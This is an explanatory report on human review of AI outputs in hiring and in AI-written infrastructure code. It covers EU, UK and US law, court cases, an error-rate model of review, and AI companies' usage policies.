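# Human Review Before Deployment: AI in Hiring and AI-Written Code for Critical Infrastructure

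## What is human review before deployment, and what can it achieve?

Human review before deployment is a required step in which a person examines an AI system's output, and can reject or change it, before it takes effect. Lawmakers, standards bodies and AI companies have written this step into their rules for many kinds of work, including hiring and critical infrastructure. In hiring, employers use automated hiring tools, meaning software that scores, ranks, filters or interviews job applicants. Engineers now also use AI to write code for critical infrastructure, meaning systems such as electricity, water, transport and communications whose failure would seriously harm the public. A recruiter who reads a rejected CV and an engineer who reads a change to a pump's software formally have much the same job, but they differ a good deal in which errors they can catch and in the consequences of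 missing one.

### From output to effect

Suppose someone applies for a warehouse job. The employer's tool extracts the work history from the CV, compares it with the job description and gives a score of 58. A manager has set the cut-off at 65, so the application goes into the reject pile, and at midnight the software sends everyone in the pile a rejection email. A person could have prevented or reversed this rejection at several points. Before buying the tool, the employer could have tested it on old applications and looked at whom it turned down. The manager could have chosen a lower cut-off. A recruiter could have read the file before midnight. After the email, the applicant could ask for a second look, but only if they know that software did the scoring. Many employers might have recruiters read only the shortlist, which is a form of human review but would leave this applicant's file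 unread.

Suppose a water utility wants a pump to stop slightly sooner as a tank fills. An engineer asks an AI coding agent to change the program on the pump's controller, which is part of the utility's operational technology, the computers and software that monitor or control physical equipment. The agent rewrites forty lines, and a second engineer reads them before the utility accepts them. This is code review, the examination of a proposed change by someone other than its author. The utility then tests the new program on a simulated tank and installs it at one pumping station before the others, which is called a staged rollout. Engineers can halt the change at each of these steps. Once the program is running, an operator in the control room watches the water level and can still stop the pump by hand, but the new program is already controlling the pump.

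In these stories, "deployment" can mean either that an organisation starts to use a tool or that a single output takes effect. System review is review of the whole tool before an organisation starts to use it, like the trial on old applications. Output review is review of a single result, such as one applicant's score or one code change. The European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS), which oversees data protection in the EU's own institutions, considers the moment before an output takes effect the most consequential, because an operator can still prevent the harm then (*TechDispatch #2/2025*, 2025). *Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026) similarly distinguishes real-time oversight, as when a radiologist corrects one patient's AI-written report, from systemic oversight, as when a designer tracks a model's performance over many cases and retrains it.

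A human is in the loop when nothing takes effect until a person approves it, and on the loop when the system acts by itself while a person watches and can step in. The second engineer is in the loop, and the control-room operator is on it. The recruiter's position depends on a setting in the software. If the emails go out at midnight unless someone intervenes, the recruiter is on the loop, even if the employer calls it something else. A person on the loop can't always prevent harm, as the Boeing 737 MAX shows. Its pilots could in principle override the system that pushed the nose down, but the EDPS recounts that they had limited information about the system and inadequate training, and struggled to override it in an emergency. Two aircraft crashed, in 2018 and 2019.

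An override is a reviewer's decision to reject or change what the AI produced. Reviewers need the authority to override. When England's exams regulator, Ofqual, used an algorithm to standardise grades in 2020, its external advisory group had no power to change how Ofqual applied it. Reviewers must also be willing to override. Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's output without enough scrutiny, and even experts are prone to it. In a 2023 experiment that the EDPS describes, 27 radiologists read 50 mammograms with AI suggestions, and their accuracy fell significantly when the suggestion was wrong, whatever their level of experience. The extreme case is rubber-stamping, where reviewers approve outputs without examining them.

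### What review is for

People who call for review want several different things from it, and an arrangement that delivers one may do nothing for another.

The most obvious aim of human review is to catch errors. The EU AI Act, for instance, requires human oversight of high-risk systems to limit risks to health, safety and fundamental rights. Sterz, Baum and colleagues (2024), in *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight*, raise the objection that organisations often adopt AI because they expect it to decide better than human experts, so it is unclear why an expert should be able to tell when it is wrong. The best answer is probably that the reviewer may know something the system does not, such as that a valve at one station sticks in cold weather. Corrêa, Garsia and Elbi (2025), in *Better together?*, list further obstacles, including too little time and too little knowledge to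 challenge a recommendation. They still find the extra safeguard preferable, at least from a regulator's point of view.

Preventing discrimination requires different evidence than catching errors does. A tool might reject older applicants at twice the rate of younger ones, yet a recruiter looking at one rejected applicant may see nothing wrong, because each rejection has some plausible ground. Only someone who looks at many decisions together can see this disparity. Gaube and colleagues therefore assign fairness between groups to longer-term oversight of aggregate data. They also point out that overseers can introduce their own biases.

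A third aim is to make somebody responsible. An AI system has no legal personality, so it can't be sued or deterred by the threat of a lawsuit. Corrêa and colleagues argue that putting a person in charge of oversight makes it easier to assign liability, which compensates victims and deters carelessness. That works only if the person could have prevented the harm. Otherwise the reviewer becomes what the researcher Madeleine Elish calls a "moral crumple zone", taking the blame for the system's failure. An employer that blames a reviewer who had four seconds per CV is deflecting responsibility.

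Finally, review can let affected people contest a decision. An applicant with a three-year gap on a CV may have spent it caring for a parent, and a reviewer can take that into account. Corrêa and colleagues treat this as a matter of empathy, and give the example of a teacher who talks to a failing student and learns of a learning disability or trouble at home. This discretion makes decisions less consistent, since a recruiter free to excuse one applicant's gap is also free to hold another's against them. People also need to know that there is something to contest, and the EDPS notes that those subject to automated decisions do not always know this. In the pump case, householders whose street floods may have a claim against the utility, but they could not have appealed against the code change beforehand.

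### When review adds errors

Whether review reduces errors depends on three quantities. Let *p* be the share of the system's outputs that is faulty. Let *d* be the detection rate, the share of faulty outputs that the reviewer catches, and *f* the false override rate, the share of sound outputs that the reviewer wrongly rejects or changes. Assume that the reviewer puts right every fault caught and spoils every sound output overridden. The error rate after review is then

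*p*(1 − *d*) + (1 − *p*)*f*

The left-hand term counts the faults the reviewer misses, and the right-hand term counts the errors the reviewer introduces. If *p* is 5%, *d* is 40% and *f* is 3%, a system that produces 10,000 outputs gets 500 of them wrong. The reviewer catches 200 of these and misses 300, but also spoils 285 of the 9,500 sound outputs. That leaves 585 errors, so review raises the error rate from 5% to 5.85%.

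Review lowers the error rate only when *pd* is greater than (1 − *p*)*f*, which means *d*/*f* must exceed (1 − *p*)/*p*. Here *p* is the system's error rate, and *d* and *f* are the reviewer's chances of overriding a faulty output and a sound one. If the system is wrong 5% of the time, the reviewer must be more than 19 times as likely to override a faulty output as a sound one. The threshold is 99 times at a 1% error rate and four times at 20%. With a tool that is wrong 20% of the time, the same reviewer would reduce errors to 14.4%. The better the system, the more discerning the reviewer has to be to improve on it, which gives the objection of Sterz, Baum and colleagues a precise form. A reviewer who approves everything has a *d* and an *f* of zero and leaves the error rate unchanged.

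The formula counts every error as equally bad, which suits hiring better than code. If a recruiter rejects an applicant whom the tool had rightly put through, that person can be wronged and loses as much as one whom the tool wrongly rejected. In code, a false override usually sends a sound change back to its author and adds some hours of work, though delaying a security fix leaves a hole open. Suppose the utility considers a missed fault a hundred times as bad as a needless rejection. In the example above, the total harm without review is 500 × 100, or 50,000 units. With review it is 300 × 100 + 285, or 30,285. Review therefore reduces the harm by nearly two fifths, even though it raises the number of errors from 500 to 585.

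The two fields also differ in how anyone would find out the values of *p*, *d* and *f*. Hiring errors affect many people, one at a time, and are seldom discovered. Even a diligent recruiter gets little feedback, because the employer never learns how a rejected applicant would have done the job and the applicant sees one refusal among many. Engineers can run code repeatedly, simulate a sensor failure or an overfull tank, and compare the result with what should have happened. In some infrastructure work, machines may be better checkers than people. Corrêa and colleagues give the example of monitoring electricity distribution, where they say the volume of data and the accuracy needed go far beyond human ability. But tests cover only the conditions that somebody thought of, and a fault that slips through can have physical effects. If the utility has installed the same program at all its stations,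 they may all fail at once. An employer can reopen a rejected application while the post is still vacant, but a utility cannot undo a flood by restoring the old program.

### How bills and company policies word the requirement

American lawmakers have written human review into bills under a confusing range of names, including "oversight", "involvement" and "meaningful review". In *Co-opting or Centering the Human Worker in the Digital Age?*, Khan (2026) sorts these human-in-the-loop provisions into four types.

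- **Simple human review** requires some human part in a decision and little more. A Virginia law of 2025 bars AI from making critical criminal justice decisions without "human involvement". Some weaker bills only make companies report whether a person took part, and others waive the duty to disclose the use of AI once a person has reviewed the output, so that a glance can serve as an escape clause.
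- **Worker-in-command** provisions give workers control over the technology, often with a right to "reject, modify, and override" its output. A California bill on critical infrastructure, SB 1011, would give workers "unimpeded authority" to override an AI model. An earlier version also banned system designs and performance metrics that might pressure them into accepting its recommendations.
- **Enhancing the weight of worker evaluation** means that the reviewer has to bring separate evidence. Under California's SB 947, which covers hiring, firing and promotion, employers could use an algorithmic recommendation only as an aid, and the reviewer would have to corroborate it independently.
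- **Protecting essential functions** means reserving certain tasks for people. An Illinois bill on nursing lists assessments, care plans and triage among the tasks that AI may not perform.

A reviewer who approves every AI output without checking it could satisfy many simple review provisions. The authority that SB 1011 would grant removes one obstacle to overriding an output, but it does not help a worker notice that something is wrong. SB 947 would help more with this, because a recruiter who has gathered separate evidence can compare it with the score, but it would also take much more of the recruiter's time. The bills that reserve tasks for people do not require review of AI outputs in those tasks, because there should be no outputs to review.

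AI companies require human review by contract. OpenAI's *Usage policies* (2026), in force since 20 November, prohibit "automation of high-stakes actions in sensitive areas without human review". These areas include employment and critical infrastructure. A year earlier, the policies used the word "decisions" instead of "actions". OpenAI defines actions to include transactions, submissions and other steps that materially affect people's rights or safety. The change matters for infrastructure because an agent that installs a program on a pump controller takes an action without making a decision about anyone. OpenAI does not specify who should do the review or how thorough it must be.

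Under Anthropic's *Usage Policy* (2026), in force since 12 November, anyone who uses its models to screen, rank, advance or reject job candidates must have a qualified person meaningfully review the recommendation before acting on it. The reviewer needs the training or experience to evaluate the output and the authority to change it, and the candidate must be told that AI played a part. Anthropic waives the review for some decisions wholly in a person's favour, such as paying an insurance claim, but not for hiring. In 2025, Anthropic applied its high-risk requirements only to consumer-facing outputs, but the current version applies to anyone who makes such a recommendation.

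For machinery, Anthropic accepts a human on the loop. Its *2026 Usage Policy update* (2026) announced new controls for cases where its model Claude takes physical actions autonomously. If equipment that could injure someone acts on Claude's output without human approval, a qualified person must be able to watch it and stop it at any time, and a controller independent of the model must enforce limits such as pressure or speed. Code that a qualified person reviews before it runs on the equipment is exempt from these controls. The utility in the example could therefore rely on review by its second engineer, or on its control-room operator together with the independent limits. Anthropic defines the risky cases by physical hazard and does not list critical infrastructure, so a faulty change that cut off a region's telephones would seem to fall outside the review requirement.

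Google's *Generative AI-Prohibited Use Policy* (2024) is the loosest of the three. In high-risk domains, it forbids automated decisions made "without human supervision" that materially harm individual rights. It lists employment as an example of these domains but doesn't mention critical infrastructure. Supervision could well mean a human on the loop. Google Cloud's customer terms separately ban "high-risk activities". According to ConductAtlas, which tracks changes to such terms, Google extended this ban to AI agents in October 2026.

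OpenAI and Anthropic can cut off customers who break their rules, but they can't easily tell from the requests that reach their servers whether a recruiter opened an applicant's file before the rejection went out.

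## What do European and British laws require of human review in hiring?

Suppose an employer receives 1,000 applications for one job. A tool scores them all and rejects 900, and a recruiter reads the other 100 and chooses whom to interview. A person has taken part in the hiring, but nobody has looked at the 900 rejected applications. In the EU, the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which has applied since 2018, restricts decisions that software makes about people on its own. The EU's AI Act regulates the tool and requires that a person be able to oversee it, but its duties for hiring tools start only in December 2027. The UK kept the GDPR when it left the EU, and relaxed the restrictions on automated decisions in 2025.

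### Decisions by software alone

Article 22 of the GDPR gives people the right not to be subject to a decision "based solely on automated processing" if it has legal effects for them or affects them in a similarly significant way. The regulation's preamble cites "e-recruiting practices without any human intervention" as an example. In *OQ v Land Hessen* (2023), usually known as the SCHUFA ruling, the Court of Justice of the European Union read Article 22 as a prohibition in principle, which an employer can break even if no applicant invokes it.

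There are three exceptions. Software may decide alone if this is necessary for entering into or performing a contract with the person, if EU or national law authorises it and lays down safeguards, or if the person explicitly consents. Consent is hard to rely on in hiring, because applicants may fear that they won't get the job if they refuse. Employers have a better chance with the contract exception. Guidelines that Europe's data protection authorities revised in 2018 give the example of a popular business that receives tens of thousands of applications and can't in practice find suitable candidates without automated screening. It is much less clear that 1,000 applications would be enough, because a recruiter who spent three minutes on each could review them all in 50 hours.

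An employer that relies on consent or the contract exception must still let applicants obtain human intervention, express their point of view and contest the decision. This review happens after the rejection, and only for applicants who ask for it. The rules are stricter for decisions that use sensitive data such as health or ethnic origin.

Many employers would rather avoid Article 22 by having a person take part in the decision. The 2018 guidelines set the test for whether that person's involvement is meaningful. As the legal scholar Metikoš (2023) summarises it in *Leg het me nog één keer uit*, the involvement must be more than symbolic, and the person must have both the authority and the competence to change the decision. To make this GDPR test more practical, the Dutch data protection authority, Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens, drew on the AI Act's article on human oversight in its *Consultation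 Meaningful Human Intervention* (2025). The guidance it published that July requires assessors to consider all relevant factors, including those the algorithm did not take into account, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Dutch Data Protection Authority released whitepaper on meaningful human intervention*. A recruiter who sees only a score and a "confirm" button could hardly consider all of those factors.

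### When the score is the decision

An employer might reply that its tool only produces scores and that people make the decisions. SCHUFA, a German company that rates consumers' creditworthiness, made a similar argument. A bank had refused a loan to a woman whom the court calls OQ, after SCHUFA supplied negative information about her. When she asked how SCHUFA had calculated her score, it described its method in broad terms but withheld the factors and their weights as trade secrets. It added that its clients made the decisions. On that view, OQ could not get a proper explanation from anyone, because SCHUFA had made no decision and the bank did not know how SCHUFA had calculated the score.

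The Court of Justice of the European Union disagreed. Article 22 applies to a decision that rests solely on automated processing and has legal or similarly significant effects. The judges read "decision" broadly enough to include calculating a score. According to the German court that referred the case, banks refused a loan "in almost all cases" when the score was too low. The judges concluded that where a score plays a "determining role" in granting credit, producing it is itself an automated decision. Otherwise, companies could avoid Article 22 by having one firm calculate the score and another issue the refusal.

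The same reasoning could apply to a hiring tool. If an employer rejects almost everyone who scores below 65, the score may well be the decision, even if a recruiter clicks "reject" on each application. But SCHUFA sold its scores to banks that made their own decisions, whereas an employer often controls the scoring and the supplier only runs the software on its behalf. The court's concern about a gap between two companies then matters less, and the question is whether anyone at the employer weighed the application.

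The court also did not set a percentage at which reliance on a score becomes too much. A commentary on Verfassungsblog (2023), a site on constitutional law, notes that the court relied on the finding that lenders nearly always follow the score. An employer whose recruiters put through a fifth of the low scorers could plausibly argue that the score was not decisive. That argument would be much harder to make if they put through two out of 900. The tool may have been right about the other 898, but the employer would need some other evidence that a person had considered them.

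### Uber's risk team

Dutch judges have examined what such evidence might look like. Uber had deactivated several drivers' accounts for alleged fraud, and the drivers asked for the data behind the decisions. Uber replied that its risk team in Kraków had investigated every case by hand after the software flagged possible fraud. The law firm BDK Advokati's *Uber judgment* describes internal protocols that required the team to analyse other facts as well as the information from the software. A lower court accepted that people had been involved.

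In April 2023 the Amsterdam Court of Appeal overturned that finding. The court said Uber had not shown that the team's work was "much more than a purely symbolic act" (quoted by the London barristers' chambers Fountain Court, 2023). Nobody had spoken to the drivers or heard their side. WageIndicator's *April 2023* summary adds that the court had no examples or figures showing that the risk team contacted drivers before deciding whether to deactivate them permanently. The judges held that the decisions about three of the four drivers were solely automated.

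Uber had reviewers and a written procedure, but it lost because it couldn't show what the reviewers had done. A policy that tells staff to "review all recommendations" is weak evidence that they did. An employer facing a similar challenge would want records of which applications a recruiter opened, what else they consulted, and why they overrode some scores.

In August 2026 the Dutch authority fined Uber €824.99 million for automatically deactivating drivers between 2018 and 2022 if they were suspected of fraud or had low customer ratings. In *Automated decisions* (2026), the French regulator CNIL, which had received the original complaint, attributes the finding to "the complete absence of human intervention". The finding also covered temporary suspensions, because drivers cannot earn while blocked. Uber has appealed. Sterling's *Dutch regulator fines Uber $966 million for automating driver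 suspensions* reports that a spokesperson told Reuters the company's policies include human reviews. These cases concern people losing work, but Article 22 applies the same test to people being refused it.

### What the AI Act requires

The AI Act places duties on the provider, which supplies an AI system, and the deployer, which uses it. These duties are strict for high-risk systems, which include tools for filtering job applications and evaluating candidates. A tool in a field the Act lists as high-risk can be exempt from that classification if it does only a narrow or preparatory task, but not if it profiles people. Scoring applicants on their likely performance is profiling, so a tool that does this would count as high-risk even if a recruiter always makes the final decision.

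Article 14 requires providers to design high-risk systems so that people can oversee them effectively while they are in use. The provider must build oversight measures into the system where that is technically feasible, specify measures for the deployer to take, or do both. How much is needed depends on the risks, the system's autonomy and the context. As far as is appropriate and proportionate, the overseer must be able to do five things:

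- Understand what the system can and can't do, and monitor it for faults and unexpected behaviour. A recruiter would need to know, for instance, that the tool misreads CVs with two columns, and be able to notice a sudden jump in rejections.
- Remain aware of automation bias. The Act singles out systems that give people recommendations, as most hiring tools do.
- Interpret the output correctly. A score of 58 might be a rank, a probability or a sum of points, and the recruiter has to know which.
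- Decide not to use the system in a particular case, or disregard, override or reverse its output. An interface that hides rejected applicants or offers no way to restore them would make this difficult.
- Intervene in the system's operation or stop it safely. In hiring, this could mean pausing a batch of rejection emails before it goes out.

A recruiter can have all of these abilities without using any of them on a given application. For remote biometric identification, such as matching faces in a crowd against a watchlist, Article 14 also requires at least two competent people to verify each match separately before anyone acts on it, with some exceptions for policing and border control. The legislators therefore knew how to require approval of each output, but they did not do so for hiring. The Act lets an employer have a human on the loop, as defined earlier.

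Article 26 requires the employer, as deployer, to follow the provider's instructions and assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. If the employer controls the input data, it must ensure they are relevant and sufficiently representative for the tool's purpose. It must monitor the tool and keep any logs it controls for at least six months. If it has reason to think that the tool poses a risk to people's rights, it must inform the provider and the authorities and suspend use. It must also tell applicants when it uses a high-risk system to make, or help make, decisions about them. Before introducing such a system at a workplace, it must tell the affected workers and their representatives.

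Under Article 86 of the AI Act, someone significantly and adversely affected by a decision that a deployer bases on a high-risk system's output can ask for an explanation of the system's role and the main elements of the decision. This right applies even when a person reviewed the decision. In the Uber cases, by contrast, the Amsterdam court limited the GDPR's right to information about a decision's logic to solely automated decisions. Metikoš objected that an algorithm can play a crucial part even when a person makes the final decision.

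The AI Act leaves the GDPR's requirements in place. An employer could give a well-trained recruiter every ability listed in Article 14 of the AI Act and still break Article 22 of the GDPR if the recruiter never considered the rejected applications. A recruiter might also read each application carefully while using a tool whose provider had ignored Article 14.

Employers and providers have until 2 December 2027 to meet the Act's duties for hiring tools, which were originally due to start on 2 August 2026. Regulation (EU) 2026/1744, published on 24 July, extended the deadlines for high-risk systems and entered into force three days later, according to the law firm Cooley's *Digital AI Omnibus Delays Key Deadlines, Introduces New Rules*. National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026) lists employment among the fields affected. Article 22 of the GDPR applies in the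 meantime.

It is still hard to say how much oversight is enough, because Article 14 sets no minimum reading time, sample size or detection rate. The European standards bodies CEN and CENELEC have been drafting a standard that covers human oversight. Once the EU publishes the reference to such a standard in its Official Journal, providers that follow it are presumed to comply with the parts of the Act it covers. The standard would help providers design the interface, but following it would not establish that a particular recruiter had used the interface properly.

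### A stricter rule for platform workers

EU law requires a human decision in one area of employment. The Platform Work Directive covers people who work through digital labour platforms, such as drivers and couriers, and member states had until 2 December 2026 to put it into national law. Under Article 10, only a human may decide to restrict, suspend or terminate a worker's account, or make an equally harmful decision. Platforms must have enough staff to oversee their automated systems. Those staff must have the competence, training and authority to override decisions, and platforms may not dismiss or discipline them for doing this job. At least every two years, platforms must involve workers' representatives in evaluating how automated decisions affect the people who work for them.

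Article 11 also lets workers ask for an explanation of a decision that an automated system made or supported, and then for a review of it. The platform has two weeks to give a precise, reasoned reply in writing. If the decision infringed the worker's rights, the platform must correct it or, if that is impossible, pay compensation.

The directive's requirement for a human decision protects people already working through a platform, but does not clearly extend to applicants. A platform would need a person to decide to close a courier's account, but the directive might allow software to reject a new courier. Article 22 of the GDPR would still restrict such automated rejections.

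### The British test

The UK's Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 replaced Article 22 of the UK GDPR with new provisions. One of these, Article 22A, treats a decision as solely automated if there is "no meaningful human involvement" in taking it. Anyone applying this test must consider, among other things, how far the decision relies on profiling, and scoring candidates for suitability normally involves profiling.

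The British test is close to the European one, but the consequences of failing it are different. Since 5 February 2026, organisations may make solely automated decisions if they provide safeguards, according to the law firm Kingsley Napley. They must tell people about such decisions and let them make representations, obtain human intervention and contest the outcome. The Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), the UK's data protection regulator, describes this as a shift "from a prohibition with exceptions to a right of challenge with safeguards", as quoted in Inside Privacy's *UK ICO Consults on Draft Automated Decision-Making Guidance*. The old restrictions still apply to decisions that rely wholly or partly on special category data, such as information about health or ethnic origin.

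In March 2026 the UK regulator, the ICO, reported on how employers were using these tools. The test in *Meaningful human involvement*, the most relevant part of the report, is whether a person has the power, freedom and skill to change the outcome before it takes effect. Most of the employers thought their tools only supported human decisions, but the evidence they supplied suggested otherwise. Hiring managers often had a dashboard showing every candidate's score, but were unlikely to look at the scores or answers of candidates near the bottom.

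The ICO gives a case study in which a tool marks each candidate red, amber or green. The manager is trained to review all the scores, but in practice concentrates on the greens, looks at some of the ambers and only glances at the reds before rejecting them. The ICO considers the red candidates' rejections solely automated, even though a person made the final click. One hiring round can therefore include both human decisions about who gets through and solely automated rejections. The fact that people designed the tool and chose its weights doesn't change this, because they did so long before anyone applied. In this report's terms, system review can't replace output review.

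Employers often filter applicants first with yes-or-no "kill questions", such as whether the applicant has the right to work in the UK. ICO's *Key findings* treats the result as enforcing a fixed rule, not as a decision, because the software does not evaluate anything about the candidate. EU authorities might disagree, since the SCHUFA ruling gave "decision" a broad meaning and an applicant whom a filter wrongly excludes still loses the job.

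The ICO's *Recruitment rewired* says that its findings come from voluntary engagement with employers, not an audit or investigation, so they don't establish how common the problem is across the economy. The ICO also cites a survey by Zinc, a company that sells background checks, in which 37% of 1,000 British HR and recruitment professionals said they automated rejections entirely. The ICO released its detailed draft guidance on the new rules for consultation on the same day as the report. The law firm Edwin Coe's *AI and recruitment* said that the ICO expected to finish the guidance later in 2026 and would then have to prepare a statutory code of practice.

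### The 900 rejected applicants

The employer with 1,000 applications could handle the bottom 900 in several ways. The table assumes that the tool evaluates applicants rather than just checking a requirement such as a driving licence, and that it uses no special category data.

| What happens to the 900 | GDPR | AI Act, from 2 December 2027 | UK law |
|---|---|---|---|
| The software rejects them and nobody looks | Unlawful unless an exception applies | Not unlawful in itself, but a competent person must be able to notice faults and reverse rejections | Lawful with safeguards |
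| A recruiter glances at the scores and rejects them all together | Probably still solely automated | As above, with some doubt about whether oversight is effective | Still solely automated, so the safeguards apply |
| A recruiter properly reviews a random 50 | The other 850 rejections remain solely automated | Useful for monitoring the tool | The other 850 still need the safeguards |
| A recruiter weighs every application and can change any result | Outside Article 22 | Goes beyond what the Act requires for each output | Outside the rules on solely automated decisions |

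Under current EU law, the employer in the original example has a legal problem. The recruiter reviews only 100 of the applications, and the other 900 are rejected automatically, so the employer would have to argue that automated rejection was necessary for entering into a contract. If that argument failed, it would have to stop rejecting applicants automatically, or have someone consider the 900 applications before the rejection emails went out, which would take another 45 hours at three minutes each. Even among the 100, if the recruiter simply invites the ten applicants with the highest scores, the other 90 could argue that the score decided their cases too.

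The AI Act would deal with the example differently. A recruiter who can see only the 100 can't tell whether the tool is wrongly rejecting people, so the employer would struggle to show effective oversight. Reading a random sample of the rejected applications would help. If five out of 50 deserved an interview, the best estimate is that the tool has wrongly rejected about 90 of the 900. The employer would then have good reason to lower the cut-off or suspend the tool. If the employer reconsidered only those five, about 85 suitable applicants would still be rejected without anyone having read their applications.

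A British employer could let the 900 rejections stand if it told the applicants how it had made the decisions and gave them a way to challenge the result. If 30 applicants challenged their rejections, a recruiter would reconsider 30 applications instead of 900. But applicants need to know that software rejected them, and the ICO found that most of the privacy notices it reviewed were not specific enough about automated decisions or how employers used applicants' information. Many employers had not put the required safeguards in place because they believed a person was already making the decision.

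## What do American laws require of human review in hiring?

An employer in California, Colorado, Illinois or New York City could let software reject the same 900 applicants without anyone reading their applications, as long as the employer met some other duties. The United States has no general equivalent of Article 22 of the GDPR. States and cities have written their own rules, and few require a person to check the software's result before it takes effect. Colorado will let rejected applicants ask for a review afterwards, while New York City and Illinois rely on audits, notices and liability for discrimination.

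| Measure | Status in early December 2026 | Human review of a rejected applicant |
|---|---|---|
| New York bill A9601 | A bill, introduced on 21 January 2026 | Would be compulsory before rejection, and again on request |
| California's privacy rules on automated decisions | Employers must comply from 1 January 2027 | Optional, but it takes the tool outside the rules |
| California SB 947 | Signed on 30 September 2026, operative from 1 July 2027 | None, because it covers only discipline and dismissal |
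| Colorado SB 26-189 | Signed on 14 May 2026, due to take effect on 1 January 2027 | On request, after rejection |
| New York City Local Law 144 | In force | None |
| Illinois HB 3773 | In force since 1 January 2026 | None |
| California's civil rights rules on automated decisions | In force since 1 October 2025 | None |

### Review before the decision

New York State Assembly bill A9601, *An Act to amend the labor law* (2026), comes closest to requiring the human review a rejected applicant might expect. It would bar employers from screening applicants with an automated system unless a person meaningfully reviewed its output before any final or adverse decision. Employers would have to tell applicants about the system and describe the human reviewer's role. Rejected applicants could ask for another human review.

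The bill defines meaningful review as "a deliberate evaluation" by someone with the authority to modify or overturn the outcome. That should rule out rubber-stamping, but the reviewer would not have to understand how the tool calculated a score or look at anything besides the score. The bill also does not make clear whether the reviewer must consider applicants one at a time. A manager might study a ranked list of 1,000 names, find the cut-off sensible and reject the bottom 900 together. Another clause makes every score, ranking and filter "subject to human evaluation and override authority", which could mean that someone must evaluate each one or only that someone must be able to. The state's labour commissioner could settle this by regulation. The bill does not require a different person to do the second review, so recruiters could be reconsidering their own decisions.

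California's privacy regulator has adopted a fuller definition of human review, but it uses the definition to decide which tools its rules cover. The rules apply to technology that replaces human decision-making or "substantially" replaces it, which means that a business uses the output to make a decision without human involvement. According to the California Privacy Protection Agency's *Final Statement of Reasons and Updated Informative Digest*, human involvement requires a reviewer who meets three conditions:

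- The reviewer knows how to interpret and use the tool's output.
- The reviewer analyses the output together with any other information relevant to the decision.
- The reviewer has the authority to make or change the decision on the basis of that analysis.

The law firm Kegler Brown explains that a business that does not meet all of these conditions is deciding without human involvement. In the example, if a recruiter reads 100 applications properly, the rules would probably not cover those 100 decisions, but they would still cover the other 900.

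California approved the rules on 22 September 2025, and they took effect on 1 January 2026, according to the California Office of Administrative Law's *Notice of Approval of Regulatory Action* (2025). Businesses have another year to comply with the part on automated decisions. Argento, Gordon and Ray, lawyers who advise employers, write in *California's Long-Awaited Final Regulations on Automated Decisionmaking Create New Compliance Challenges* that the rules generally cover for-profit businesses that operate in California and either have revenues above $26.6 million or process large volumes of personal data. They add that the rules may cover even a simple filter that screens out applicants without a required certificate. The British regulator, by contrast, treats such a filter as enforcing a fixed rule.

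An employer whose tool is covered must assess the tool's risks, tell applicants beforehand how it will use the tool, and explain on request how the tool reached its result. People can normally opt out of automated decisions, but an employer may refuse if it uses the tool solely for hiring decisions and the tool works for that purpose and does not unlawfully discriminate. An earlier draft required the employer to have evaluated the tool and set up policies and training before it could use this exception. The agency dropped that condition, along with a duty to notify people after an adverse decision. When the exception applies, an applicant in California will be told that software may make the decision but will have no right to have a person review it.

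Existing employees have more protection than applicants. If an employer uses software to decide whether to demote or dismiss an employee, the employee can opt out unless the employer offers an appeal to a human reviewer. The reviewer must meet the same conditions and consider whatever the employee submits.

The agency's first draft would have covered tools that "substantially facilitate" human decisions. *What Is ADMT*, from SHRM, an association of HR professionals, quotes the draft's example of a score that a reviewer uses as "a primary factor". The draft would have covered such a tool even if a recruiter was involved. After businesses and others commented, the agency narrowed the definition to decisions made without human involvement. It now expects this part of the rules to cover 5,233 firms, or 10% of businesses.

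This gives employers a reason to have someone review each result, but it also lets them review the tool's outputs instead of the tool itself. If a trained recruiter analyses every score and every CV, the tool does not count as making automated decisions, so the employer does not have to assess its risks on that ground. The definition sets no minimum detection rate, so this holds even if the recruiter catches hardly any of the tool's mistakes.

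### SB 947: dismissal and discipline

California's SB 947, which its supporters call the No Robo Bosses Act, requires someone to check the software's output, but not in hiring. Khan's summary of the bill included hiring and promotion, but the enacted text, available in GovBuddy's *SB 947* (2026), applies the review duty only to "a disciplinary or termination decision". It also defines an employee as a person whom an employer employs, which excludes applicants. Khan's mention of hiring may come from earlier drafts. The California Senate Committee on Labor, Public Employment and Retirement's *SB 947* (2026) shows that the March version listed hiring among "employment-related" decisions. But the bill used that term to restrict employers' reliance on customer ratings, and the review duty was already limited to discipline, termination and the deactivation of workers' accounts.

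From 1 July 2027, an employer may not rely solely on an automated system to discipline or dismiss someone. If it relies "primarily" on the system's output, it must direct a person to corroborate the decision. The employer can't use the output if this person cannot corroborate it or finds it inaccurate, incomplete or misleading. An employer that relies on the output less than that does not have to arrange a review.

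The law does not define "solely" or "primarily". When the same words appeared in a 2025 bill, the employers' law firm Fisher Phillips complained in *California Set to Restrict AI Use in the Workplace* that there was no clear guidance on how to tell them apart. For a dismissed worker, the distinction between relying primarily on the software and merely taking it into account matters more, because an employer that merely took it into account owes no review. Once someone has shown that an employer used such a system, the burden of proof shifts to the employer, which must show either that it did not primarily rely on the system or that it complied with the law. However, the clause that shifts the burden refers to "a disciplinary or deactivation decision". Legislators removed "deactivation" from the main duties and seem to have missed it here, so lawyers may well argue over whether the clause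 covers dismissals.

What counted as corroboration also changed as the bill went through the legislature. The March version required an "independent investigation" whenever software assisted in a decision. By June, the bill required one only if the employer relied primarily on the software, according to the California Legislature's *SB 947*, an analysis for the Assembly. The enacted law does not require an investigation. The reviewer may use other information, such as personnel files, peer reviews or witness interviews, or may use the same data the system used to produce its output. Khan gave SB 947 as an example of a law that makes the reviewer bring separate evidence, but the enacted version does not require this.

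The Senate committee used the case of a man named Diallo to support SB 947. His entry pass stopped working, the company's computers locked him out of every system, and he was escorted from the building. His manager could do nothing, and the company took three weeks to discover that a previous manager had been laid off and had not renewed Diallo's contract in a new computer system. A reviewer who checked the dismissal against the system's own data would have found an expired contract and upheld the mistaken dismissal, while one who asked Diallo's manager whether he was supposed to leave would probably have discovered the mistake at once. SB 947 might not have applied to Diallo, because it covers systems derived from machine learning, statistical modelling, data analytics or AI, and software that cuts off access when a contract expires may not be any of these.

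An employer that has relied primarily on a system must tell the employee so in writing when it announces the decision, and state that a person reviewed and corroborated the output. The employee can ask for a description of their data that the system used. The state's labour commissioner and public prosecutors can enforce the law, with a civil penalty of $500 per violation. Legislators removed a right for workers to sue on their own behalf, according to successive drafts collected in CalMatters' *SB 947* (2026). A collective agreement can waive the law if it does so explicitly and protects workers from algorithmic management in some other way.

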